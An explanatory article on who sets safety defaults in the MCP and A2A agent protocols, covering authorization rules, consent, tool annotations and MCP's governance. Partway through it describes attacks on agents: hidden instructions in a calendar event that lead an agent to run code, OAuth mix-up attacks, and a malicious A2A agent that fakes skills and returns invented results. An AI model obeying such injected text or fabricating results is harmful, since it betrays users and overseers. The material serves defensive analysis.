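# Who sets the safety defaults in agent interoperability protocols

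## What is a safety default, and where can it be set?

An agent interoperability protocol is a shared set of rules that AI agents use to connect to other software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out, for instance by searching a database or sending a message. Any agent that supports the protocol can use any service that supports it, so the agent's maker does not have to write a separate connection to each one.

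Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate a task to another, in April 2025. Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to IntuitionLabs.

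A default is what a system does when the developer, administrator or user makes no choice. A permissive default lets a connection or action proceed without a check, while a restrictive default blocks it until the other side passes a check or someone allows it. In both protocols, several parties each set some of the defaults, often without knowing what the others have done, and no master setting controls them all.

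### A request to delete a file

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to clear out old drafts, and the assistant asks the company's file server to delete a document. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the assistant the host. The host is the application the person uses, and it manages connections and is responsible for obtaining consent. It contains a client, which communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools or data, in this case a tool named `delete_file`. A server can run on the employee's own laptop or on a remote machine. This one is remote, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

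In A2A, a client agent hands a task to a remote agent, which performs it. The remote agent also publishes a description of itself called an Agent Card. If the assistant passed the whole clean-up to a records agent, the assistant would be the client agent and the records agent would be the remote agent. The records agent might then use MCP to reach the file server.

Most developers use a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library for building clients and servers, instead of writing the protocol's messages by hand, so they inherit whatever the SDK's makers decided.

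Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes the few messages needed to delete the document. The client asks the server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and it may add annotations, which are labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The language model picks `delete_file` and fills in the document's name. The client then sends the call, and the server deletes the document and reports the result.

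A server that checks its callers refuses any request without an access token, a string that lets a program act for a user within stated limits. The client then sends the employee's browser to an authorization server, where she logs in and agrees to the access, and the client attaches the resulting token to every later request. This process follows OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens. A token's limits are called scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* gives `files:read` and `files:write` as examples, and a server can refuse a client that has only `files:read` until it returns with a token that allows more.

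Five defaults bear on the safety of this request:

- Identity of the caller: does the server answer a client that has shown no token?
- Scope of permission: does leave to read files bring leave to delete them?
- Human approval: does the host ask the employee before it sends the call?
- Trust in descriptions: does the host believe the server's own labels?
- Logging: does anyone keep a record from which the company could later work out who deleted what?

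MCP has many other defaults, such as the JSON Schema version that applies when a tool's author doesn't specify one. These defaults exist mainly to keep programs compatible.

### How binding is a requirement?

A specification sets out what software must do to take part in a protocol. A few capitalised words show how binding each clause is. Bradner (1997) defined these words for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets implementers do otherwise if they have valid reasons and have understood and weighed the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to each vendor.

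Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, settled that words such as MUST and SHOULD carry their special meanings only in upper case. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) adopts that rule but states in lower case that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", so this "must" has only its ordinary English meaning. The sentence may still be binding, since Leiba also noted that text can bind without the key words. But the *Tools* document uses the capitalised SHOULD on the same point. An assistant that deletes the draft without asking has therefore gone against a recommendation, and its maker can argue that it has broken no MUST.

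Some MUST requirements apply only to implementations that support an optional feature. For example, a client that supports authorization MUST attach its token to every HTTP request, but authorization itself is OPTIONAL. Such requirements can still be useful. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client that offers one-click set-up of a server on the user's own machine MUST show the exact command and get approval before running it. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind that rule, developers might otherwise build dangerous installation flows unknowingly.

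Users can leave a safeguard switched off even when an unconditional MUST in a standard requires products to include it. In *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, Schiller (2002) recorded the position of the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's core standards. He distinguished what a product MUST implement from what its users MUST use. A company running a protocol on a closed network might reasonably turn security off to gain speed, he wrote, but the product must still include it so that the company can turn it on if circumstances change. He warned that protocols meant for protected environments tend to end up on the open internet.

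Neither of Schiller's terms specifies whether a safety feature is on or off when the product arrives. That makes four degrees of obligation, which people often confuse.

| Degree | Must the product contain the safeguard? | If nobody touches the settings | Can the operator turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | No | Absent, or as the vendor left it | Yes |
| Mandatory to implement | Yes | Either on or off | Yes |
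| On by default | Not necessarily, but where it exists it starts active | On | Yes |
| Mandatory to use | Yes | On | No: the exchange fails without it |

If the file server's check on its callers is "optional", some products will not have one. If it is "mandatory to implement", every product will have the check, but it may be off by default and users may never turn it on. If it is "on by default", someone has to deliberately turn it off to run the server without it. If it is "mandatory to use", a server running without the check could not take part in the protocol.

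MCP's current revision has examples of the stronger degrees, though not for this check. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to carry the protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, and requires the server to reject a request that lacks either. The client's name is only recommended. The sender reports it and nothing in the protocol verifies it, so a client can fill in every mandatory field and remain anonymous. The same document also fixes a default setting. Software may offer to fetch parts of a tool's input description from the network automatically, but that feature MUST be off by default.

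A practical advantage of a rule that is mandatory to use is that the other side notices a breach. A developer whose client omits the protocol version gets an error on the first attempt and fixes it the same day. A server cannot tell from an incoming message, however, whether a person clicked "allow". MCP's 2025 specification states that MCP "cannot enforce" its consent principles at the protocol level.

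### Six places where someone can choose

The maintainers of the specification choose first. For the deletion, they leave the check on callers optional and recommend human approval and logging by the client. They require servers to have "proper access controls", but the server's author decides what counts as proper. Their default for descriptions is cautious, since a tool without labels is treated as one that changes things and may destroy them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Whoever writes the next layer of software decides what the maintainers leave open.

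Whoever writes an SDK or another shared library usually sets the default. If they don't, the programming language's own default may apply. In one client library, documented on Docs.rs' *smg-mcp 2.2.0* page, a code comment describes the defaults as conservative, with "destructive" set to true. But a programmer who creates a set of labels with the library's plain constructor and fills in nothing gets "destructive" set to false, because that is Rust's default for a yes-or-no field. Other developers depart from the specification on purpose. ToolUniverse, a library from a Harvard laboratory, labels tools read-only and non-destructive by default. The comment beside the setting mentions database queries, for which these labels make sense, but they would be false for `delete_file`.

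Next, the file server's author decides whether to demand a token, how finely to divide the scopes and how to label each tool. If the author does none of this, the server answers anyone who can reach it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those which include it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. The server's list of supported scopes is a less obvious default. If the server refuses a request without naming the scope it needs, the client should ask for every scope on that list. MCP's maintainers intend the list to be minimal, but if an author includes both `files:read` and `files:write`, clients will request the power to delete at the first login.

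Developers can just as easily leave tools unlabelled. MCP's own example server, which exists to teach developers, had labels on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the maintainers merged a change by olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

The maker of the host application decides whether a dialog appears, and hosts differ in what they do when nobody chooses a setting. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses a server's labels to decide when to seek approval. The Model Context Protocol post reports that hosts vary in how strictly they treat unlabelled tools as dangerous, and that most take installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust. In such a host, the employee or a colleague decided to trust the file server weeks earlier, when they added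 it. Even when a developer chooses a good setting, it may not take effect. In January 2026, Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) announced that the toolkit-level confirmation setting in Agno, a framework for building agents, "now correctly applies" to MCP tools.

A company administrator can override much of this, but until one does, employees can connect any assistant they like to any server they can reach. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets administrators decide centrally which servers employees may use, through the same system that handles their logins. He attributes it to demand from organisations that could not adopt MCP without such control. An administrator can also install a gateway, a program between clients and servers that inspects each message. The design principles in Microsoft's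 *MCP Security Gateway* require every component to deny a request when something goes wrong, rather than silently let it through. A gateway is also a good place to keep a log. The NSA found that many implementations either have no log or record minimal detail.

The user decides last and with the least information. The employee can refuse the deletion if the host asks her, or restrict the assistant beforehand if it allows that. Most people probably leave such settings unchanged. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a read-only mode for its MCP tools, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the same post on annotations. An approval can also become outdated. The NSA warned that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities without anyone asking them again. If the employee approved the file server when it could only read files, and its author added `delete_file` a month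 later, she may never have been asked about deletion.

### How a lower layer undoes or repairs a default

The specification presumes that unlabelled tools are dangerous, but this restrictive default is easily lost. Suppose the developer of the company's file server uses a library that labels every tool read-only, and never changes the label on `delete_file`. The server now sends an explicit label, so the presumption of danger no longer applies. The host must distrust labels from untrusted servers, but the administrator has marked the company's own server as trusted. The host therefore skips the confirmation dialog, as MCP's maintainers suggest for read-only tools, and the assistant deletes the document without asking, although nobody decided to allow that.

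An administrator can also add protections that a server's author left out. Suppose the file server's author omitted authorization, which is optional. The administrator can put a gateway in front of the server that requires proof of the employee's identity, limits deletion to the records department and logs each call. The document is then safer than the specification requires, without any change to the server's code.

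Such repairs cover only the traffic that passes through the layer where they are made. A server behind a gateway is still open to a second assistant that connects directly to the server's address, unless the administrator also closes that route. A dialog in one host doesn't affect calls from another. The check on callers therefore has to be at the server or directly in front of it, where every request arrives.

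Human approval is harder to move to the server. MCP lets a server request more input before it acts on a call, so the file server's author could also add a safeguard here, for example by requiring the employee to type the document's name in full. But the host relays both the request and her answer. If the host filled in the answer itself, the server would receive a reply that looks the same as hers.

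## What do today's agent protocols require, and what do they leave optional?

The company's file server could conform to any revision of MCP so far without checking who is calling it. Since March 2025 the maintainers have written detailed rules for doing that check well, but they have never required it. Similarly, A2A requires a remote agent to describe itself to its callers but lets its operator leave the description unsigned.

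### How MCP's authorization rules grew

MCP's revisions carry dates instead of numbers, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the latest as the fifth release.

| Revision | Status of authorization | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Outside the core specification | None: client and server may agree on their own method |
| 2025-03-26 | OPTIONAL | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
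| 2025-06-18 | OPTIONAL | Clients must name the server a token is for |
| 2025-11-25 | OPTIONAL | Clients can identify themselves by a web address |
| 2026-07-28 | OPTIONAL | Clients check which authorization server sent a reply |

At launch, Model Context Protocol (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core specification, with a note that the maintainers were considering ways to add them. The omission mattered less then because early users, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, downloaded servers and ran them locally. Unlike a server on the internet, one that runs on an employee's laptop and communicates only with the assistant that started it has little need to verify callers' identities.

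The March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. Model Context Protocol (2025) already called authorization OPTIONAL, and every revision since has kept that wording. In the maintainers' worked example, the MCP server was also the authorization server. A developer who followed this example to build a file server would have had to handle logins and issue tokens as well as serve files.

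In June 2025 MCP's maintainers moved token issuing and user login from MCP servers to a dedicated authorization server (Parecki, 2025). A company can use its existing login system for this.

The June revision also required clients to name the server they want a token for. Model Context Protocol (2025) says the aim was to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Suppose the employee also connects her assistant to a travel-booking server that turns out to be malicious, and that both this server and the file server rely on the company's login system. If tokens named no recipient, the travel server could use the token it received to read the company's files. The file server must refuse any token that names another server as its recipient. This works only if the authorization server writes the recipient into the token. Clients must ask for that even when the authorization server doesn't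 support it.

The November 2025 revision changed the recommended way for a client to identify itself to an authorization server, which must happen before a user can approve the client's request. The March 2025 text had recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers automatically on first contact, since clients can't know every server in advance. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The client's identifier is then a web address where its maker publishes the client's name and the addresses to which a login may return. This ties the client to a domain, although whoever controls the domain may still be dishonest. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the scheme also creates a new risk, because a malicious client could supply an address inside the authorization server's own network and make the server send requests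 there.

The July 2026 additions listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) prohibit clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. They also require clients to check an authorization server's name when a reply contains one. The maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, but it will stay available for at least twelve months.

### From the 401 response to the checked token

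Under the July 2026 rules, as Model Context Protocol sets them out, the assistant's first contact with a protected file server goes as follows.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", and points to a document about itself. It should also name the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client fetches that document, which lists one or more authorization servers, and picks one. It then fetches the authorization server's own description and records its issuer, a web address that serves as its name.
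3. The client obtains an identifier from an earlier registration, from its own metadata document or, with older authorization servers, by registering on the spot.
4. The client generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse. It opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser and passes along the hash, the scope and the file server's address.
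5. The employee logs in and agrees. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a temporary code and, if it follows the recommendation, with its issuer name.
6. The client compares that name with the one it recorded, character by character, and stops if they differ.
7. The client sends the authorization server the code and the original secret. The authorization server confirms that the secret matches the hash from step 4 and returns an access token. A thief who had intercepted only the code could not complete this step.
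8. The client repeats its first request with the token attached. The file server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and names this server as its recipient. Then it answers.

Step 6 protects against a mix-up attack. Suppose the malicious travel server uses its own malicious authorization server. The client records the authorization server's name and sends the employee there, but that server redirects her browser to her company's real login page. She logs in, and the company's authorization server issues a code. Without the name check, the client would send this code to the malicious authorization server, which could exchange it for a token to the company's files. The check stops the client from sending the code because the company's name doesn't match the one the client recorded.

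The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) described the check as a defence that takes little effort against an attack that is more prevalent in MCP, where one client deals with many servers. However, the check is also permissive by default. Authorization servers SHOULD send their name, but the client proceeds without it if the server has never announced that it sends one. The maintainers expect to change that SHOULD to a MUST in a future revision and have encouraged implementers to start sending the name before then.

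The employee's later request to delete a draft needs more permission, so the file server replies with status 403 and names `files:write` as the required scope. The client then requests that scope along with all the scopes it requested before. This keeps the assistant from losing access the employee has already granted, but its permissions tend to grow as the work goes on.

### Does MCP mandate OAuth?

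The July 2026 revision of MCP does not mandate OAuth, although some coverage says it does. A company whose file server has never required a token can adopt the revision without adding that requirement. Hyrax's *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026), a vendor's post from the day of the release, said that the revision forces every enterprise with remote MCP servers to audit its authentication.

Both views have some basis in the same document. Under its authorization rules, servers MUST publish the document described in step 2 and MUST check whom a token is for, and clients MUST name the server they want to reach. The sentences that set these requirements contain no conditions, but a statement near the top limits them all. Authorization is OPTIONAL, and "when supported", implementations that use HTTP SHOULD conform to the rules. The duty to check tokens therefore applies only to a server author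 who has decided to support authorization and to do it MCP's way. Someone who protects the file server with a plain password has only departed from a recommendation. The November 2025 overview, in Model Context Protocol (2025), even allows for this, since clients and servers MAY negotiate their own custom strategies.

Summaries also tend to omit conditions. The June 2025 list of changes records only that clients must now name the server they want a token for. In announcing the July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that clients must validate the issuer before redeeming a code. The Agentic AI Foundation, explaining the same rule, added that it applies when the issuer is present. A reporter working from the shorter version could easily conclude that the check always takes place.

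The advice is the opposite for servers on the user's own machine. The host usually starts such a server and communicates with it through the program's standard input and output, a connection called stdio. Implementations that use stdio SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules and should instead take any credentials from their environment, such as from a setting on the laptop. The claim that MCP requires OAuth is therefore wrong for these servers, even as a description of good practice.

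At the end of October 2026, the Model Context Protocol draft on the official site still listed authorization as OPTIONAL. The maintainers seem to mean this literally, since their guidance on tools covers servers without authentication. For these servers, they advise making the identifiers of shopping baskets and browser sessions hard to guess, because anyone who has an identifier can use it.

A mandate would take time to reach deployed software. In January 2026, two months after the November 2025 revision, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented.

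### A person who can refuse

Authorization determines which program may call the file server and with what permissions. The employee may still want to see a deletion before it happens, but MCP's rules on this are weaker.

The Model Context Protocol's guidance on tools recommends (SHOULD) that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Developers of host applications can interpret this in several ways. A dialog before every call would satisfy it, and arguably so would a stop button or a list of tools that the person has blocked in advance.

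The document's more specific advice doesn't make clear which operations call for confirmation. In one place, applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts "for operations". In another, clients SHOULD ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations", which the document doesn't define. Under the first wording, the assistant would ask before opening a draft. Under the second, it might ask only before deleting one. Clients SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that she can notice if, for example, a request to a translation service contains a customer list. The protocol itself doesn't require any particular form of user interaction.

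The July 2026 revision turned one recommendation about users into a requirement. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the client. The maintainers wanted every prompt to trace back to something the user or her agent had started, so that none would appear "out of nowhere".

The same revision lets servers ask without holding a connection open while they wait for an answer. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the release announcement that this would let the company's tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. The change makes that safeguard easier to add, but Supabase's engineers still decide whether to add it.

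*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found that none provides human escalation. The paper defines this as the protocol specifying when and how a decision goes to a person with authority. MCP's requests for user input did not count, because nothing in the protocol triggers one when a decision is risky or the agent is unsure. This standard is demanding for a protocol that mainly connects programs to tools, because the paper is concerned with groups of agents that make decisions together, such as whether a system meets compliance rules.

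### Labels that nobody has to act on

A host that wants to ask the user only about dangerous calls needs a way to recognise them. Model Context Protocol (2025) added tool annotations in its March 2025 revision to help hosts do this. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, and each has a default.

| Annotation | What it answers | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
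| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, as opposed to adding to it? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

Clients should thus also presume that an unlabelled tool is unsafe to call repeatedly and that it contacts the outside world. The rule that clients MUST distrust labels from untrusted servers should strengthen this presumption of danger. If an untrusted server labels `delete_file` as read-only, a careful client will ignore the label and presume that the tool is dangerous.

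But no MUST requires a client to act on that presumption, whether by warning the employee about a destructive tool or by blocking it. A host can correctly classify `delete_file` as destructive and still call it without pausing. The default determines how to interpret a missing label, but the host's maker decides what the host does as a result.

The designers of annotations argued from the start about how clients should treat the ones they can't trust. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the history of annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought they would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with one it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The maintainers compromised by calling each annotation a hint, making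 distrust the rule, and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

The case for keeping the hints is strongest where one company runs both the host and the server. Its administrator knows who wrote the file server's hints and can base policy on them, for example by requiring approval for every tool marked destructive. A host can also combine hints with other evidence. Warnings require less trust than reassurances, because little is lost if the host asks the user for approval after an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, whereas a false "read-only" hint could lead to the user losing the document.

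One argument against relying on these labels is that each describes a single tool, while a tool's risk can depend on which other tools the agent has, as with `search_emails` in the post's example. Researchers have shown an attack in which the agent reads a calendar event through a calendar server, mistakes instructions hidden in the event for a command, and carries them out with a tool that runs code. An accurate label on the calendar tool would not stop the model from obeying. At most, the host could use the label to recognize that the session now contains outside text and require approval for later calls.

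By the time of the post, contributors had filed five proposals for new or related labels, including one that GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote together after running into gaps in production. The maintainers suggested testing each proposal by asking what a client would do differently because of the label. They also distinguished hints from contracts, arguing that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee should come from the authorization layer or the tool's runtime environment. For a file server, this means giving an assistant that should only read a token without `files:write`. The server will then refuse to delete files for that assistant, however the tool is labeled.

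### What an A2A Agent Card promises

A2A relies on self-description even more than MCP does, because a client chooses a remote agent partly by what the agent's operator has written about it. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the protocol, in which an Agent Card declares who the agent is, where to reach it, what skills it offers and how callers must authenticate, for example with OAuth or an API key. The operator gives each skill an identifier, a name, a description and tags. A records agent's card might list "deletes expired drafts under the retention policy".

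Signing the card is optional, although according to Lotfi and colleagues, a signature is the protocol's only means of verifying an agent's identity during discovery. A client that receives an unsigned card can still use ordinary web encryption to confirm which site it came from. But if someone broke into that site and replaced the address of the records agent with their own, the client would have no signature to check. A signature shows who published the card but gives no evidence that the agent can do what the card lists.

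Lotfi and colleagues looked for security flaws that would remain in A2A even if every party obeyed every MUST and SHOULD and switched on every optional safeguard, including signing. With the help of language models, they broke the specification into 929 statements and used these to build a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 possible moves between them. They then searched the map for sequences of permitted moves that would defeat one of A2A's own security goals. The search produced 17 candidates. An automated check removed one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, discarding a duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented, which left 11 flaws.

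A2A's rules tie each task to the client that created it, but they do not tie a conversation to the client that started it. An agent can keep a conversation's history under an identifier. Suppose the legal department has been discussing a dispute with the records agent. Another client with a valid login, if it knew the identifier, could open a new task in that conversation and receive answers that draw on the legal department's messages. It could also leave messages that would distort later answers.

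Another arises when agents delegate in a chain. The employee's assistant passes a task to the records agent, which passes part of it to an outside archive, and the archive asks for credentials. That request travels back along the chain without any record of who made it, so to the employee it looks like a request from her own assistant. If the records agent is malicious, it can keep the credentials she supplies and reuse them. Each agent has authenticated correctly to its neighbour, but A2A doesn't carry the employee's identity past the first step.

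In a third scenario, a malicious agent advertises skills it lacks, receives confidential data with the task and returns invented results, and none of this counts as a protocol error.

The researchers found these flaws in A2A's specification. They did not attack running systems, and some agents' developers may have added their own checks. For instance, how easily an attacker could learn a conversation's identifier depends on how the agent generates and stores it. The researchers also built a machine-checked model of each of the three flaws. In each model, the attack was possible with A2A's existing protections and impossible once they added the missing feature. This is good evidence that stricter defaults alone would not be enough for A2A, because an operator can't switch on a protection that the protocol lacks.

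The researchers reported the conversation and delegation flaws to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee replied and began working with them on the specification. Version 1.0.1 came out in May 2026. Kang and Diponegoro say it introduced a mechanism for extensions, although Lotfi and colleagues cite an extensions field already in 1.0.0. They propose using such an extension for skill attestations, which are signed statements in which a third party vouches for a skill. Under their proposal, an agent MAY attach an attestation, and a client MUST verify it before handing over a sensitive task. An operator could still go without one but would lose sensitive work from clients that followed the rule.

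A2A also limits what human approval can achieve. By design, a client can't see a remote agent's reasoning or the tools it uses. The employee can approve the assistant's decision to hand the clean-up to the records agent, but her assistant can't see each deletion that follows. Any dialog about the deletions would have to come from the records agent.

### Where the protocols' defaults differ

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). It identifies twelve protocol-level risks and rates the likelihood and impact of each when a system is created, operated and updated. Its experiment measures how often an MCP call reaches the wrong server when a client is connected to several.

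This can happen because a tool's name only has to be unique within its own server. If the company's file server and a stranger's server both offer `delete_file`, the client must decide which one receives the call. MCP's maintainers recommend that clients tell such tools apart, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server, and warn against using the server's self-reported name, since two servers may share one. Both points are recommendations (SHOULD), not requirements. A client that follows neither might send the employee's request, including the document's name, to the stranger. Anbiaee and colleagues attribute the risk to the lack of a mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider.

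ANP puts identity in its lowest layer, where agents use decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identities that no central registry issues. The same layer encrypts their messages end to end. In MCP, checking callers is optional, and the developer has to add the check. Agora is furthest from ANP, since its design assumes that agents cooperate and defines no explicit threat model.

The protocols also differ in record-keeping. Kang and Diponegoro looked for logs that would reveal tampering and let someone reconstruct a decision. They gave MCP partial credit because its tool calls return structured responses. They gave A2A no credit because its tracing extension only links related messages. ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, also got partial credit. The blockchain makes its registry entries hard to alter unnoticed, but the standard does not define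 which events an auditor would need.

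## Who decides what the standards say?

Changing OPTIONAL to MUST in MCP's authorization rules would take five votes, because a change to the specification needs more than half of the eight maintainers who can vote. Two of the eight can veto the result. A committee of company representatives steers A2A. The IETF, which writes many of the standards MCP builds on, does not decide by voting.

### How a clause of MCP changes

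Suppose a security engineer at the employee's company wants MCP to require every file server on the internet to check its callers. MCP's maintainers accept corrections and clarifications as ordinary pull requests, which are suggested edits to the specification's files. A change that breaks compatibility or is controversial needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and Model Context Protocol gives "a change to how authorization works" as an example.

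When the project introduced SEPs in July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) described them as the main way "for anyone to propose changes to MCP". The engineer can still write one, but only people with the rank of Member can open a pull request on the specification. According to Model Context Protocol, that rank takes two to three months of steady contributions. Until she has it, a working group's leader or the proposal's sponsor has to open the pull request for her and name her as the author. Her proposal then goes through these steps:

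1. She persuades the working group that covers authorization to sponsor it. The core maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves, but they say that in general they won't. After 180 days without a sponsor, a proposal becomes dormant and the maintainers close it, though she can revive it later.
2. She or a colleague builds a working prototype. A design on paper is not enough.
3. The sponsor puts the proposal forward for formal review. Release managers order the queue by how well each proposal fits the roadmap, and then by date.
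4. The core maintainers hold a recorded vote that stays open for seven days. Absences and abstentions don't count in favour. Five votes against reject the proposal, and if neither side reaches five it returns to draft.
5. She writes the final specification text. The project also needs a test for each MUST and SHOULD in it, or a documented reason for leaving one out.

In Model Context Protocol, a working group's leader can also close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, although its author can appeal to the core maintainers. The November 2026 roadmap has a priority area for agent identity and enterprise security, where the engineer's idea would fit, but the deliverables listed there don't include a mandatory check on callers.

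Her timing matters too. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project announced a move to two releases a year, and the next is due on 30 March 2027. Proposals for that release must be complete by a "soft freeze" in mid-January. If she misses that deadline, her rule will have to wait until September. During the last month before a release, the maintainers will accept only critical security fixes and fixes for defects that would block the release, and each needs a full vote of the core maintainers. A new duty to check callers would probably not qualify, since it reverses a deliberate choice. The freezes also help security, because they give SDK developers a settled text to implement and time to test it.

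### Who holds the votes

| Role | Usual way in | Say over the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Contribute anything | Can comment and write proposals |
| Member | Two to three months of activity, a sponsor or two, and no objection from other Members | Can open pull requests and lead a working group |
| Maintainer | Six months as a Member, then approval by the core maintainers | Can act as sponsor for a group |
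| Core maintainer | Six months as a maintainer, then approval by the lead maintainers | Votes on proposals |
| Lead maintainer | The other lead maintainers choose a successor when one leaves | Votes, can veto any decision, appoints and removes core maintainers |

An outside security researcher taking the usual route would need at least fourteen months, and then an invitation, to get a vote. The lead maintainers can shorten this by appointing someone directly.

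The two people with a veto are the lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Soria Parra created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, who has since given up his role. Model Context Protocol reports that Delimarsky works at Anthropic and previously worked at Microsoft. He is also one of the main authors of MCP's security rules, having co-written the authorization rules and introduced the requirement that clients name the server a token is for.

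The six other voters are Clare Liguori of AWS, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Paul Carleton and Kurtis Van Gent. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* introduced Alexander as a member of Anthropic's MCP team.

Each seat belongs to a person, so if Liguori left AWS, she would keep her vote and AWS could not send a replacement. Soria Parra (2025) wrote in *Model Context Protocol Governance* that one reason for this was to prevent "capture by any single organization". However, the rules do not limit how many core maintainers may work for the same company, and both lead maintainers came to the role from the company that created the protocol.

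Changing the governance rules is harder than changing the protocol. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it. There are currently eight core maintainers, including the two lead maintainers, so an amendment needs six votes. A company that wanted a seat for people who use MCP servers would first have to persuade one of the lead maintainers, Soria Parra or Delimarsky, to propose it. The lead maintainers can also remove any of the other six voters.

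Soria Parra wrote and sponsored the amendment rule in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025). He considered letting any maintainer propose amendments but thought this could make the project unstable. He also rejected electing a departing leader's successor because he thought elections would be slow and potentially disruptive. The minimum comment period is five days, because he considered 30 days excessive for a group that meets every two weeks.

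### A proposal that passed and one that stalled

Emily Lauber, a product manager for identity at Microsoft, wrote the proposal that became MCP's check on the authorization server's name. She was not a core maintainer. *SEP-2468* (Lauber, 2026) is dated 25 March 2026, and the revision released four months later included the rule.

OAuth already had two defences against mix-up attacks. In one, the client uses a different return address for each authorization server, so a code that arrives at the wrong address reveals the attack. Lauber ruled this out because MCP now recommends that clients identify themselves with a fixed document, which can't list a return address for every authorization server. In the other, the authorization server includes its name in its reply. *RFC 9207*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, had already standardised this at the IETF, so MCP's maintainers only had to decide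 whether to require it, and from whom.

The proposal could have stopped for lack of a sponsor or working code, or over compatibility. Carleton, one of the eight voters, sponsored it, and Delimarsky was among those who reviewed it in a working group on mix-up attacks that Lauber facilitated. Developers had already built the check into the Go and TypeScript SDKs. Compatibility was a problem because some host applications did not pass the authorization server's name from the browser's reply to the SDK. Once those applications upgraded, their logins would fail with any authorization server that had promised to send its name. The maintainers accepted those failures.

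They did not go as far as requiring every authorization server to send its name. Some servers don't send it, and companies outside the project run most of the servers, so Lauber left it as a recommendation. The project's tests for the rule cover only clients, so a server that ignores the recommendation does not fail any test.

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have made less progress with their proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations. It would let a server mark a tool call's results as private, sensitive or from outside sources, and the marks would persist as the agent kept working. If the employee's assistant had read a confidential contract, her host could then ask before letting it send anything out. Morrow had a draft in November 2025, and it was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. In late November it was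 not in Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, which lists accepted and final ones. The annotations item in the November roadmap concerns older labels for a piece of content's audience and priority, which the maintainers may drop.

A related proposal of Morrow's stalled at the first step, finding a sponsor. A tool that can both read and delete files has to carry the label "destructive" even for a call that only reads. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) would let the host query the server about the risk of a particular call before making it. Delimarsky asked whether Morrow was still looking for a sponsor. Morrow replied that some major companies were interested but that he was "not sure how best to identify a sponsor". He found one about ten weeks after opening the proposal. An automated message later noted that the sponsor had not been active on it for 18 days.

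At that time a single maintainer could sponsor a proposal. Since autumn 2026 a whole working group has had to agree, unless the core maintainers step in. Morrow and Reichel run an interest group on tool annotations, but an interest group can only make recommendations, so they need to find a working group or start one.

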